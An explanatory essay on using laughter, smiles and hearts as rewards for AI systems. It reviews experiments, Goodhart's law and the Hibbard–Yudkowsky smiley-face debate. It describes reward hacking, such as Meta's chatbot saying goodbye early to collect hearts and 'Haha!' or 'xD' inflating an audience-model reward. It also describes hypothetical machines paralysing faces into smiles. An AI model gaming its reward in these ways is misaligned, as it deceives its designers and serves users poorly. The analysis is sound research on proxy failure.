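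Weber and colleagues wanted to find out whether smiles and laughs were enough by themselves. Their robot, which had a movable face, could make sounds, pull faces, tell three types of joke or combine these. It chose among categories and then picked an item from the category at random, so that it would not keep telling the same joke. Training went as follows:

1. The robot tried every category once.
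2. A webcam and a headset microphone recorded the listener from the punchline to the end of the joke.
3. Software estimated, 2.5 times a second, how likely it was that the listener was smiling and how likely it was that they were laughing.
4. The robot received a reward between 0 and 1, half of it from the average smile score and half from the average laughter score.
5. From then on, the robot usually chose the category with the highest expected reward, but one time in ten it chose at random in case another category was better.

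The researchers left silent moments out of the laughter average so that a short laugh would still count. The robot also took into account whether the listener was already smiling or laughing, since a category that works on an amused listener may fail on a bored one.

A robot performed for 24 students, giving each of them two sessions of 25 jokes, sounds or grimaces. It learned from their reactions in one session and chose at random in the other, and half of the students had the learning session first. The average reward differed by 1.2 percentage points between the learning and random sessions, less than the standard error of 1.6, so there was no clear sign that learning had helped.

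Weber and colleagues then compared only the first sessions, in which 12 students had the learning robot and 12 had the random one. This time the learning robot did better, by 0.87 standard deviations. Students who had started with it also kept smiling and laughing more in their second session, when the robot chose at random. The researchers attribute this to a good first impression and conclude that the robot had learned the students' sense of humour.

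But the results would look the same if the 12 students who started with the learning robot happened to smile more readily than the others, because they would then smile more in both sessions. Groups of 12 can easily differ like this by chance. The two groups rated their own sense of humour about the same, but that doesn't measure how readily they smile. Comparing each student's two sessions removes such differences, and that comparison found no clear effect. First impressions may explain the results, but the experiment can't rule out the simpler explanation that one group smiled more readily.

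The students didn't favour the learning robot either. Asked which robot they preferred, 54% chose the one they met last, 25% the one they met first, and the rest couldn't decide. On some questions, students rated the random robot as funnier. Weber and colleagues think this was because the random robot varied its act more. The learning robot used the same category at least seven times in 88% of its sessions, compared with 17% for the random robot.

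The robot found something that got laughs and did it too often, without flattering or pressuring anyone. Its reward depended on the reaction to each item separately, but people may enjoy a pun more if they haven't just heard four others. The robot also credited some laughs to the wrong joke, because some students took a while to understand a joke and laughed only after the robot had started the next one.

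### Drawings that make people smile

The sketching experiment by Jaques and colleagues had a clearer result. They started with Sketch RNN, a neural network that draws simple objects and animals. It represents every drawing as a list of 128 numbers, and changing the numbers changes the drawing. The researchers trained it on facial expressions in four steps:

1. Sketch RNN produced drawings from random lists of numbers.
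2. A web app showed 334 of them to 28 people and filmed their faces. Software scored expressions such as amusement, contentment, sadness and concentration, and compared each score with that person's average.
3. A second network learned to predict these scores from a drawing's list of numbers.
4. A third network, the generator, learned to alter the numbers so that the predicted scores improved.

The second network is a reward model. It had little to learn from, with only 63 to 69 drawings of each kind of object.

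To decide which expressions to reward, the researchers had first asked seven people to rate the quality of 30 drawings. Higher ratings went with more amusement (a correlation of 0.55) and contentment (0.58), and with less concentration (−0.58) and sadness (−0.41). The generator's goal was therefore to increase amusement and contentment and reduce concentration and sadness. With only 30 drawings, the true correlation for amusement could plausibly be from about 0.23 to 0.76. The ratings also measured quality rather than humor, and people can smile at a good drawing of a crab without finding it funny.

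The trained model did better than the original in two tests in which neither the participants nor the researchers knew which model had made which drawing. In one, 76 people showed more amusement and less sadness at the trained model's drawings. Contentment and concentration also changed in the intended direction, but by amounts that could be due to chance. In the other, 79 people chose between pairs of drawings, preferring the trained model's 2,843 times (62%) and the original's 1,770 times (38%). Participants averaged about 59 votes each, so a few people who voted often could have had a large influence, but the margin is wide.

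The vote matters because the generator's training did not use it. If the generator had only learned a trick for making people smile, people would have had no particular reason to prefer its drawings when asked. Rewarding smiles seems to have improved the drawings in people's judgement, which is good evidence that such a reward doesn't have to replace quality with tricks.

The smiles were often misleading. Jaques and colleagues noticed that people smiled at the idea of an AI that draws, and at their own faces on the webcam feed. One person beamed at a drawing that was no better than a scribble. People also looked sadder the more drawings they had seen, so a drawing shown late in a session could score badly because the viewer was bored. But smiles at the idea or the webcam feed don't favour any particular drawing, so with enough viewers the generator can still learn which ones people like.

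A cause of smiling that varies from one drawing to another is a bigger problem. The generator seems to have learned that people smile more at cats with larger, smiling faces and whiskers. This may be contagion, but that is an inference the drawing experiment did not test. People might smile back at a drawn cat, as they did at the laughing faces in the experiment by Mitschke and colleagues, whether or not the drawing was good.

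The vote can't settle this, because people may simply like smiling cats. But contagion can't easily explain why the crabs and rhinoceroses improved. The original model's rhinoceroses often looked nothing like the animal, and the trained model's were more realistic. A better test would show people well-drawn cats with neutral mouths next to badly drawn cats with smiles.

People may also change their expressions if they think a machine is learning from them. For *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues asked 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam to train a character in a Mario video game. The visitors pressed keys to mark good and bad moves while a camera filmed them. The researchers told some visitors that their expressions would also count, although only the key presses did.

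Those visitors exaggerated their expressions, which made it easier for software to predict from their faces which key they would press. In a later simulation, a game character could learn from these predictions alone. A deliberate smile is clearer than a spontaneous one, but it is explicit feedback, like pressing a button.

### A chatbot rewarded for "ha"

A year after the sketching experiment, Natasha Jaques turned to laughter in text with another group of researchers, including Ghandeharioun, in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of messages and replies. They trained new bots on these stored conversations so that they could check the bots before anyone talked to them.

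One of the rewards was the number of times "ha" appeared in the user's next message. (A replication would need to exclude words like "what" and "that", which also contain "ha".) The researchers chose this reward because of laughter's social role, which Premise 1 treats as a defect in the measure. Laughter helps people build solidarity, and the researchers cited Provine on its importance for affiliation. They did not assume that a bot that gets laughs is funny.

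The other rewards included positive emotion in the user's words, longer conversations and questions asked by the bot. A bot trained in the simplest way on all the rewards combined asked a question in every turn and padded each reply to the maximum length, producing nonsense such as "where did you say to me?" The researchers prevented this by penalising the bots for drifting too far from ordinary language. The penalised bots wrote more plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful.

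The researchers compared the rewards by training a separate bot on each one. Online workers chatted with the bots and rated them from 1 to 7. A follow-up paper, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), repeated the comparison with a different underlying language model, more conversations and a partly different set of rewards. The table gives the results for the bot trained on laughter alone, with its rank among the eight bots in each experiment. The ± figures are 95% confidence ranges. The vote score combines users' upvotes and downvotes, and 0 is average.

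| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1.96 ± 0.38 (7th) | 2.53 ± 0.47 (joint 3rd) |
| Empathy | 3.20 ± 0.55 (2nd) | 3.08 ± 0.48 (joint 5th) |
| Vote score | −0.15 (8th) | 0.06 (2nd) |

The 2019 rankings appear to fit premise 4 but are too unreliable to confirm it. People found the bot trained on laughter kind but a poor conversationalist, and gave it the worst votes of the eight bots. However, the confidence ranges of all eight overlap on both quality and empathy, and the pattern disappeared in 2020.

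In the 2019 experiment, the bot trained on laughter became the most supportive and cheerful of all the bots, as measured by counts of stock phrases such as "you're not alone" and "happy for you". It learned to reassure people, but there was no sign that it had learned to tell jokes. It also didn't clearly learn to get more laughs, perhaps because users typed "ha" so rarely that it had few examples to learn from.

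These models were small and weak by current standards and could produce at most 30 words or word fragments at a time. They could repeat a kind phrase but probably couldn't write a good joke. A system can learn only from behaviour it sometimes produces, so a current model that can write jokes might respond quite differently to the same reward.

The 2020 experiment also provides some support for the designers. Users laughed more in response to the replies they upvoted, so typed laughter was some indication of which replies they liked. But bots trained on a mixture of eight rewards, including user laughter, got more laughter and lower ratings than the original language model. People rated the original 2.65 for quality and the two best trained versions 2.23 and 1.98. The trained bots repeated themselves more, which may explain the lower ratings. Laughter made up only a tenth of the mixed reward,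 so it can't be the only cause.

### Hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues tested the idea on a far larger scale, with people using Meta's AI chatbot. Users could press and hold a reply to add a heart, which they did for about one message in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts because they were common enough overall, clearly positive and related to whether people kept using the chatbot. When the share of hearts in a person's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Satisfied people probably both give hearts and come back, so this doesn't show that getting more hearts would make anyone return.

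The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of which had received a heart. The model estimated the probability that a chatbot's reply would receive a heart, given the reply and up to ten turns of conversation. When it scored one reply that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the correlation between the model's average score for a version and the change in hearts when real users tried that version was 0.95.

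Training then combined rewards for predicted hearts, helpfulness as annotators judged it, and safety. For each prompt, the system wrote four answers and learned from the best-scoring one, again with a penalty for drifting. The researchers kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and changed only the weight on hearts. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

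| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The reward worked in the narrow sense that real users gave more hearts. The 28% rise is well established, but the 9.7% rise could plausibly be from about 1% to 19%. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people already gave the most hearts.

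Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to its answer about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the moderate version. The aggressive version was noticeably less helpful than the baseline, but still close to it.

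The best-known result is that the trained system began to say goodbye to users who weren't leaving. Users often gave a heart to close a conversation on a friendly note, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have received one, and the system learned the association. It answered one user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly. Both trained versions ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline did.

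A heart on a goodbye message is probably thanks for the whole conversation, but the reward model credits it to the goodbye because it is attached to that message. Weber's robot similarly credited a late laugh to the next joke. Saying goodbye sooner to get hearts is a clear case of reward hacking, because it doesn't make the conversation any better.

However, the goodbyes account for very little of the rise in hearts. If a message containing "bye" is twice as likely to get a heart, wherever it comes in the conversation, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else. The most visible other change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks, although replies were no longer than before.

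It is harder to decide whether the change in tone counts as reward hacking. If someone uses a chatbot for company and wants it to be warm, a heart is a fair sign of success. But someone who asks about a medicine needs a correct answer, and Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling true replies from false ones. The model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely send a heart after a refusal.

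Han and colleagues recorded visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version. But use of "bye" had already nearly tripled in the moderate version, so looking for noticeably odd replies is a lenient test. The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. That would discourage pointless goodbyes, but perhaps not cheerful answers that are slightly worse than they could have been.

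The study shows that a system can learn people's habits of sending reactions as well as what they like. It does not show that a reward for hearts makes a chatbot less funny, because the researchers did not measure funniness, and a heart can express affection, gratitude or a farewell as easily as amusement.

### Simulated audiences and recorded ones

In more recent work, the laughter can come from a language model instead of a person. In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) trained a language model to be good-humoured in ordinary office conversations, such as one about sorting a supply closet. A second language model played the other person, and the reward for each reply rose with the probability that that model's next message would begin with laughter.

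Larson then looked for ways to cheat. Adding "Haha!" to the end of a reply typically multiplied the predicted probability of laughter by nearly 600, although the starting probability was usually tiny. A laughing emoji multiplied it by about 300, and "Nice!" by about three. Laughter from the other speaker also raised the score of the next reply, whatever that reply contained, probably because laughter often follows laughter in the text the audience model learned from.

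Larson's remedy was to delete laughter from both speakers' messages in the copy that the audience model reads. This worked for the expressions on Larson's list, but "xD" and three emojis that weren't on it still raised the score a lot. Deleting laughter may also remove something that makes a conversation funnier for people, but Larson did not test this.

Larson also tried a reward that didn't use laughter. It favoured replies that were surprising but still made sense in context, an idea close to many theories of humour. It accepted 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies whose words Larson had shuffled into nonsense, so a reward that avoids laughter isn't necessarily better.

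Larson added the "Haha!"s himself to test the reward, and the trained model did not learn to use these tricks. Expressions that could still inflate the reward remained rare in its replies. But the model didn't become much funnier, even by the audience model's measure. In one run, predicted laughter made up 60% of the reward and barely changed. In the final run, it rose by 0.009, short of the 0.015 target Larson had set beforehand. The overall score improved mostly because fewer conversations failed basic checks, such as staying on topic.

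This result fits poorly with premise 4, that the system *will* learn to please or manipulate. Even if a reward can be fooled, 200 steps of training may not be enough for the system to learn how. It might have learned in a longer run, or if the model had written "xD" more often by chance.

Recorded audiences are another source of laughter. In *StandUp4AI*, Barriere, Gomez and colleagues (2025) collected 334 hours of stand-up comedy in seven languages, from 3,617 videos posted mostly by television comedy channels on YouTube. Software marked every word that the audience laughed after, about 128,000 words or 4% of the total. Because nobody had to rate the jokes, this method can produce far more labels than a panel of raters could.

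The labels are rough. When people marked the laughs in 70 of the videos by hand, the software's labels scored 0.58 out of 1 against theirs, on a measure that accounts for both missed laughs and false alarms. The researchers also ignored each laugh's loudness because recording levels varied so much, so a chuckle counts as much as a roar. A model trained to predict the laughs from the comedians' words scored only about 0.42 on the same kind of measure. It had no access to the comedians' voices, faces or timing, which also affect whether an audience laughs.

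Barriere and colleagues built the collection to help computers detect humour, but a designer could use such a detector as a reward model for jokes. It would then reward whatever comes before laughter in a comedy club, including good punchlines but also the comedian's habits for signalling that a punchline has arrived. The labels do have one advantage over a user's laughs, because the system being trained can't change how a recorded audience reacted, whereas it can flatter a user into laughing.

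### Alternatives to counting reactions

Some developers want to train systems on emotion without relying on users' raw reactions. Hume AI's *Emotional Intelligence Is a Training-Time Property, Not a Prompt* argues that telling a voice assistant to sound warm produces the same generic warmth in every situation. The company, which sells voice technology, recommends training a reward model on human raters' judgements of recorded speech, such as whether the assistant's delivery suited the moment and whether it responded to what the user's voice conveyed.

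Hume AI also wants designers to keep this reward separate from the reward for completing the task, so that an assistant can't make up for a neglected task by being warm. Meta's aggressive version had a separate helpfulness reward, but it still became less helpful as it gained hearts. Separate scores let designers see when this happens, but the weights still determine how much helpfulness the system gives up. Hume AI has a commercial interest in this kind of training and offers no experiment to support its argument.

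*WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model that learns from users' follow-up messages, including the emotion in them. Under its labelling instructions, "Interesting, then what happens if we scale it?" is a good sign because it builds on the answer with clear enthusiasm. A question with no emotional cue is neutral by default, but the labeller may then judge the quality of the answer. Without this fallback, the system would learn mainly from people who express enthusiasm in writing and would often miss users who are satisfied but don't show it.

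For jokes, explicit comparisons remain a strong alternative to signals such as laughter and smiles. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) describes a system that came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish in a joke-writing contest judged by people. For each task, language models wrote 50 candidate jokes, and a preference model chose among them. The preference model learned from about 2,500 judgements in which people picked the better of two jokes. It compared jokes on 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and a clear punchline.

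The preference model predicted people's choices 77% of the time on comparisons it had not seen. When the researchers asked a language model which joke was better, it was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The contest shows that a designer can build a successful joke-writing system without recording any laughter. Whether comparisons work better than laughs remains untested, because the contest didn't include an otherwise identical system trained on laughs.

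Asking people directly which joke is funnier avoids mistaking a polite laugh for amusement, but the answers depend on whom the designer asks. When Tikhonov and Ivanov trained the preference model on Reddit votes, it predicted users' choices on their own joke-comparison site only 51% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

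## Proxy validity: when a correlated measure fails as a goal

Reddit votes barely predicted choices on Tikhonov and Ivanov's joke site, but they may still have been a good guide to what Reddit users like. A proxy is good or bad only for a particular use, and its validity is how well differences in the proxy reflect differences in what one cares about in that use. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy is useless to a boxer who has to make a weight limit, but it works well for someone checking whether a diet is working, because the error is the same every morning.

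A proxy's validity depends on what someone wants to know and what they do with the measurement. If two strangers at a bus stop laugh together, that is a fair sign that they are getting on but a poor sign that either of them said anything funny. Counting laughs may help a researcher compare existing jokes but mislead a designer who trains a system to get more laughs. Premise 3 is a strong form of this worry, that the system will find *whatever* raises the measure.

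### Rapport as a goal

Some designers may want to reward rapport, the sense of getting on with someone, for its own sake. If laughter depends mostly on company (premise 1), rewarding it suits a designer who wants people to enjoy the conversation better than one who wants funnier jokes. The team that rewarded a chatbot when users typed "ha" chose laughter partly because it helps people build solidarity.

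Many users may also want company. Someone who lives alone and asks an assistant for a joke at breakfast may not mind how good the joke is, just as few people choose their friends for their jokes. Someone practising Spanish with a chatbot will probably keep going longer if the conversation is relaxed. A designer who insisted on funniness would be judging these conversations by the quality of the jokes rather than by what the users want from them. These users aren't being fooled either, since they can know the jokes are weak and still enjoy themselves.

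In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard wrote that it could be dangerous to build machines that want to be with people, because people sometimes want to be alone. He suggested rewarding a machine when people want to be with it, so that it would try to attract company without forcing itself on anyone.

So laughter isn't a bad reward just because it is social, but much social laughter doesn't reflect rapport. Participants in Stillman and colleagues' study laughed more at an interviewer who controlled their money, so their laughter was not good evidence of rapport. Laughter is a fair measure of rapport only among people who feel free not to laugh. Rapport also leads to trust, which can do harm if it is undeserved. For example, a user might follow an assistant's bad tax advice because they enjoy chatting with it.

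### Choosing the best of 16

A simple model shows what a designer gets by rewarding laughter. Let L be how much laughter an output gets and F how funny the listener finds it. Let S be its social pull, meaning everything else that draws a laugh, such as warmth, flattery or a chuckle after the punchline:

L = F + S

The model makes three assumptions:

- F and S both follow bell curves with an average of 0. F has a standard deviation of 1, which sets the unit for everything else.
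- F and S are independent, so funnier outputs are neither warmer nor colder than the rest.
- The system produces 16 outputs, and the designer keeps the one that gets the most laughter.

Picking one output from a batch is a reasonable simplification of real training, which adjusts a system gradually. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that training against a reward model behaves much like choosing among random draws from a bell curve.

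The result depends on how much social pull varies from one output to the next. Suppose its standard deviation is 2, twice that of funniness. The steps are:

1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the variance of L is 1 + 4 = 5 and its standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24.
2. L and F vary together only because L contains F, so their covariance is the variance of F, which is 1. Their correlation is 1 / (1 × 2.24), or about 0.45.
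3. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winning output's laughter is therefore about 1.77 × 2.24 = 3.95 above average.
4. With bell curves, each part contributes to a high total in proportion to its variance. Funniness supplies one fifth of the 3.95, which is 0.79, and social pull supplies four fifths, which is 3.16.

The 1.77 in step 3 comes from a standard formula:

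expected highest of 16 = ∫ x · 16 φ(x) Φ(x)¹⁵ dx ≈ 1.77

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of draws that fall below x. The formula adds up every value the highest draw could take, weighting each by the chance that one of the 16 draws lands there and the other 15 land below it.

Suppose the designer holds the setting constant, with the same voice and greeting each time and no chuckling, so that the standard deviation of social pull falls to 0.5. The variance of L is then 1.25, and the same steps give very different results.

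| | Social pull varies widely (2) | Social pull nearly fixed (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between laughter and funniness | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Rise in funniness | 0.79 | 1.58 |
| Rise in social pull | 3.16 | 0.39 |

Even in the worse case, choosing by laughter makes the output funnier. Choosing by a direct measure of funniness would increase funniness by 1.77, and choosing by laughter increases it by 1.77 times the correlation between laughter and funniness. But social pull rises four times as much as funniness, so whether the result is desirable depends on whether social pull is good, bad or harmless.

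Suppose that what matters is funniness minus some cost of social pull:

true value = F − kS

Here k is the amount of funniness needed to make up for one unit of social pull. In the first case, the winning output's true value differs from the average by 0.79 − 3.16k. This is negative when k is above 0.25, so the designer would then do better to pick an output at random. With the setting nearly fixed, k would have to exceed 4 before choosing by laughter did harm. If the social pull is friendly rapport, k may even be negative, and rewarding laughter is then better than its effect on funniness suggests. Rewarding the same laughs could therefore improve a companion app but harm an app for testing comedy scripts.

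The model also shows when a system would please people *instead of* amusing them, the outcome predicted in premise 4. If F and S are independent, funniness always rises. It stops rising only if funny outputs tend to have less social pull, perhaps because a reply full of compliments has little room for a joke. When social pull has a standard deviation of 2, its correlation with funniness must be −0.5 to cancel the gain, and more negative for funniness to fall. When the standard deviation is 0.5, no correlation can cancel the gain. Premise 4 therefore requires a fairly strong trade-off between being funny and being pleasing, as well as a system that can vary how pleasing it is. The argument gives no reason to expect such a trade-off, and many good comedians are also charming.

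### What the system can change

The social pull in the model belongs to the outputs, but most of what makes everyday laughter social does not. Whether a listener is alone or at a party, for instance, has nothing to do with which joke the assistant picks. Company can go in as a separate term:

L = F + S + C

Suppose C has a standard deviation of 5 across all the occasions on which people hear jokes, so company matters far more than anything else, while S still has a standard deviation of 0.5. Across everyday life, the correlation between laughter and funniness is only about 0.2, as someone who accepts premise 1 would expect. But if one person hears all 16 jokes in the same company, C adds the same amount to each and cannot affect which one wins. The winner is still funnier by 1.58.

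The danger therefore depends on how far the system can vary the social situation, and not on how much everyday laughter is social.

If each of the 16 jokes goes to a different person in different company, C no longer cancels out, and the gain in funniness falls to about 0.35. If 100 randomly assigned people hear each joke, the differences in company mostly average out and the gain recovers to about 1.44. Adding listeners does not reduce the effect of S, because a flattering reply flatters every listener.

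The correlation can also fall after the designer checks it. A designer might test the proxy on a list of plain riddles, find a correlation of 0.89 and start training. If the system then learns to use compliments, and this raises the standard deviation of S from 0.5 to 2, the correlation drops to 0.45, even though people laugh for the same reasons as before.

Training therefore doesn't distinguish good ways of raising a measure from bad ones, so Premise 3 is correct on this point. But a system can raise a measure only by changing things it controls, and it may not discover even the methods available to it. For example, Larson's model did not learn to write "Haha!", although doing so would have greatly increased its reward.

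### Goodhart's law

Economists and AI researchers call the general problem Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives his 1975 observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it to control something. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both are too sweeping, since the proxy in the worked model still does some good after it becomes a target.

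David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant made the law more precise in 2018 by separating four ways a proxy can fail. The definitions in the table follow *Embedded Agency* and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020).

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example with laughter |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy matches the goal imperfectly, so a top score is partly due to something else | The output that gets the most laughs is less funny than its score suggests |
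| Extremal | The relationship breaks down outside the usual range | An occasional chuckle from the assistant charms people, but constant chuckling irritates them |
| Causal | The proxy and the goal go together, but changing one does not change the other | Meta's chatbot said "bye" more often because hearts tend to come at the end of friendly chats |
| Adversarial | Someone games the proxy | A system finds a noise that the laugh detector mistakes for laughter, and plays it |

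The worked model contains only the regressional kind. *Embedded Agency* illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone, and describes it as the easiest kind to beat, because people can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount a high score. In the model, a designer who sees laughter of 3.95 should expect funniness of only 0.79. This prevents disappointment but doesn't produce a funnier joke, because every output's score shrinks by the same fraction and the same output still ranks first.

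Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because a system's behaviour can change sharply as it becomes more capable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example of causal failure. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to score answers by length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper describes adversarial failures as unlikely in its own experiments because the systems it studied weren't capable enough, and it warns that its findings might not hold for systems that are.

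The model's assumption of a bell curve matters. Choosing the best of 1,000 outputs instead of 16 raises the 1.77 in the model to 3.24, and funniness and social pull rise in the same proportion. If choosing the best of 16 did good, choosing the best of 1,000 therefore does more. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same kind of model, with a measure equal to the goal plus a discrepancy, and finds only a weak form of Goodhart's law when the discrepancy follows a bell curve. When extreme discrepancies are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, a higher score can mean a worse output among the highest-scoring outputs.

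This can happen in the laughter model if one output in 1,000 happens to contain a trick that adds 10 to its laughter and nothing to its funniness, with the standard deviation of social pull still at 0.5. A batch of 100 outputs usually contains no trick, and the winner is funnier than average by about 2.0. A batch of 1,000 probably contains at least one, and an output with the trick beats the best output without it. The larger batch therefore raises the winner's laughter score but lowers the average gain in funniness to about 1.2.

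### Reward models pushed too far

Experiments on reward models show the same rise and fall. The usual design, which Aouad and colleagues describe, uses a large "gold" model in place of people. A smaller reward model learns from the gold model's judgements, and a system then trains on the smaller model's scores. Researchers can check the system against the gold model at any point, which would be far too expensive with real people. As the system moves further from its starting point, its gold score first rises with the square root of the distance. Later it levels off or falls, while the smaller model's score keeps rising, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). The survey adds that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the problem, but each round helps less than the one before.

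Aouad and colleagues worked out how much improvement a given amount of feedback can support. Their upper limit on the average gain in true reward is:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is how much the true reward varies between answers, K is how far training may move the system from its starting point, M is the number of comparisons people have made, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A designer with few comparisons should keep K small, since moving the system further adds risk without adding to what the data can support. The limit grows slowly with data. If K is large and p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion only about doubles it. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

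This analysis is too optimistic for laughter because it assumes that people's choices differ from the true reward only by chance. Chance errors average out as data accumulates, but errors from social influence don't, so even a million laughs at a flattering assistant's jokes would not reveal that the jokes are poor.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) covers story writing, which is closer to joke writing than most of the tasks in these tests. Its gold model learned to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit, and agreed with the votes 79% of the time. Smaller models, used as judges, learned to imitate the gold model's choices. Some reasoned in writing before choosing, while others answered immediately. The judges that reasoned agreed with the gold model more often at every size. But when the judges were used to train story-writing systems,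 the ones that answered immediately produced better writers, as judged by the gold model, in seven of eight matched comparisons.

Training raised one reasoning judge's agreement with the gold model from 60% to 83%, but the writer that learned from this judge ended up worse than one that learned from the judge's untrained version. The first writer's rating, calculated from head-to-head contests as in chess, reached 803 and then fell to 501 as its training continued. The second writer finished at 542. A designer who had tested the two judges only on existing stories would have chosen the trained one.

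Raychev and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not have caused this, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. A follow-up with a different model as the reference was inconclusive. The gold model may also be a poor guide to how people would rate the new stories, since it was trained only on stories written by people. But a designer who finds that laughs predict ratings for existing jokes has run the same kind of test that was misleading here. The correlations between smiling and amusement in people also come from such tests, since nobody in those experiments was trying to produce more smiles.

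### Tiny smiling faces

Hibbard's 2001 column also started a long argument about the most extreme way a reward for smiles could fail. He distrusted rules for machines because they are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine might look for loopholes like a lawyer. He proposed giving machines emotions instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then "hard-wire the result of this learning as the innate emotional values" of more intelligent machines, which would get positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were not.

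In Hibbard's proposal, machines would count smiles but also learn to predict future happiness and measures such as health. He warned against reducing their values to a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. His example for them was a mother who values each child and gives the most attention where it is needed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence criticised the proposal in a book chapter he circulated in 2006. He imagined a neural network that had learned to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, and asked whether it would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling person. If a superintelligent machine took its values from that network, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?"

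Hibbard argued in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that this scenario was contradictory because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face, when even simple networks could learn the difference. Yudkowsky agreed in his email *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) that a superintelligence could tell them apart, but argued that noticing a difference between two things doesn't settle how to classify them. The training examples might include smiles, frowns, cats and boats, but no molecular smileys. Two rules could then fit every example and still disagree about the molecular smiley.

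In Yudkowsky's view, intelligence wouldn't necessarily help, because the machine has no separate purpose that would lead it to correct a bad rule. In an earlier email, he wrote that the machine isn't given the code to review and return if it is wrong: "The AI *is* the code." While the machine was weak, it could not make molecular smileys, so nobody would have had a chance to mark them as mistakes. Once it could, the vast number of smileys would far outweigh people's frowns.

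Hibbard had already changed his proposal in a 2004 paper, where he suggested that machines keep relearning what happiness looks like and be rewarded when people agree with them. In his email of 15 June 2006, he argued that people mostly agree on categories, which is how they understand each other, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn the same categories. People agree, for example, that a molecular smiley is not a human being. He also said that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper.

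Hibbard's answer to the problem of categories looks stronger now than it did in 2006. Current AI systems have learned from enormous amounts of human writing and can explain why filling a galaxy with smiley faces would not make people happy. But a system can know what people meant by a reward and still not act on it, just as a student can know that an exam is meant to test understanding and still memorise last year's answers.

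Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* also argues that the goal could fail even if the machine's idea of a smile matched Hibbard's exactly. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so the goal seems to work. With enough power, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a similar example in *Superintelligence* (2014), where a machine given the goal "Make us smile" decides to "paralyze human facial musculatures into constant beaming smiles". An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies explains that programmers who chose this goal might picture the AI telling funny jokes, because people don't naturally think of paralysis as a way to cheer anyone up.

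In the worked model, a paralysed face is an output with enormous social pull and no funniness. It resembles the trick that adds 10 to laughter, except that a powerful machine would search for it deliberately rather than find it by chance.

### What the objection needs

The paralysed smiles follow only if several things are true together:

1. The reward depends on the smile, whatever causes it.
2. The machine pursues the reward itself in new situations, and not the habit of pleasing people that earned the reward in training.
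3. The machine has the power to produce smiles without pleasing anyone.
4. Producing them that way earns more reward than pleasing people does.
5. Nobody corrects the reward or stops the machine in time.

The first is true of Weber's robot and of any other system that takes its reward directly from a smile detector. The third is false of that robot and of an assistant that chooses jokes on a phone. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, makes the similar point that all failures of this kind require great success at building a competent machine.

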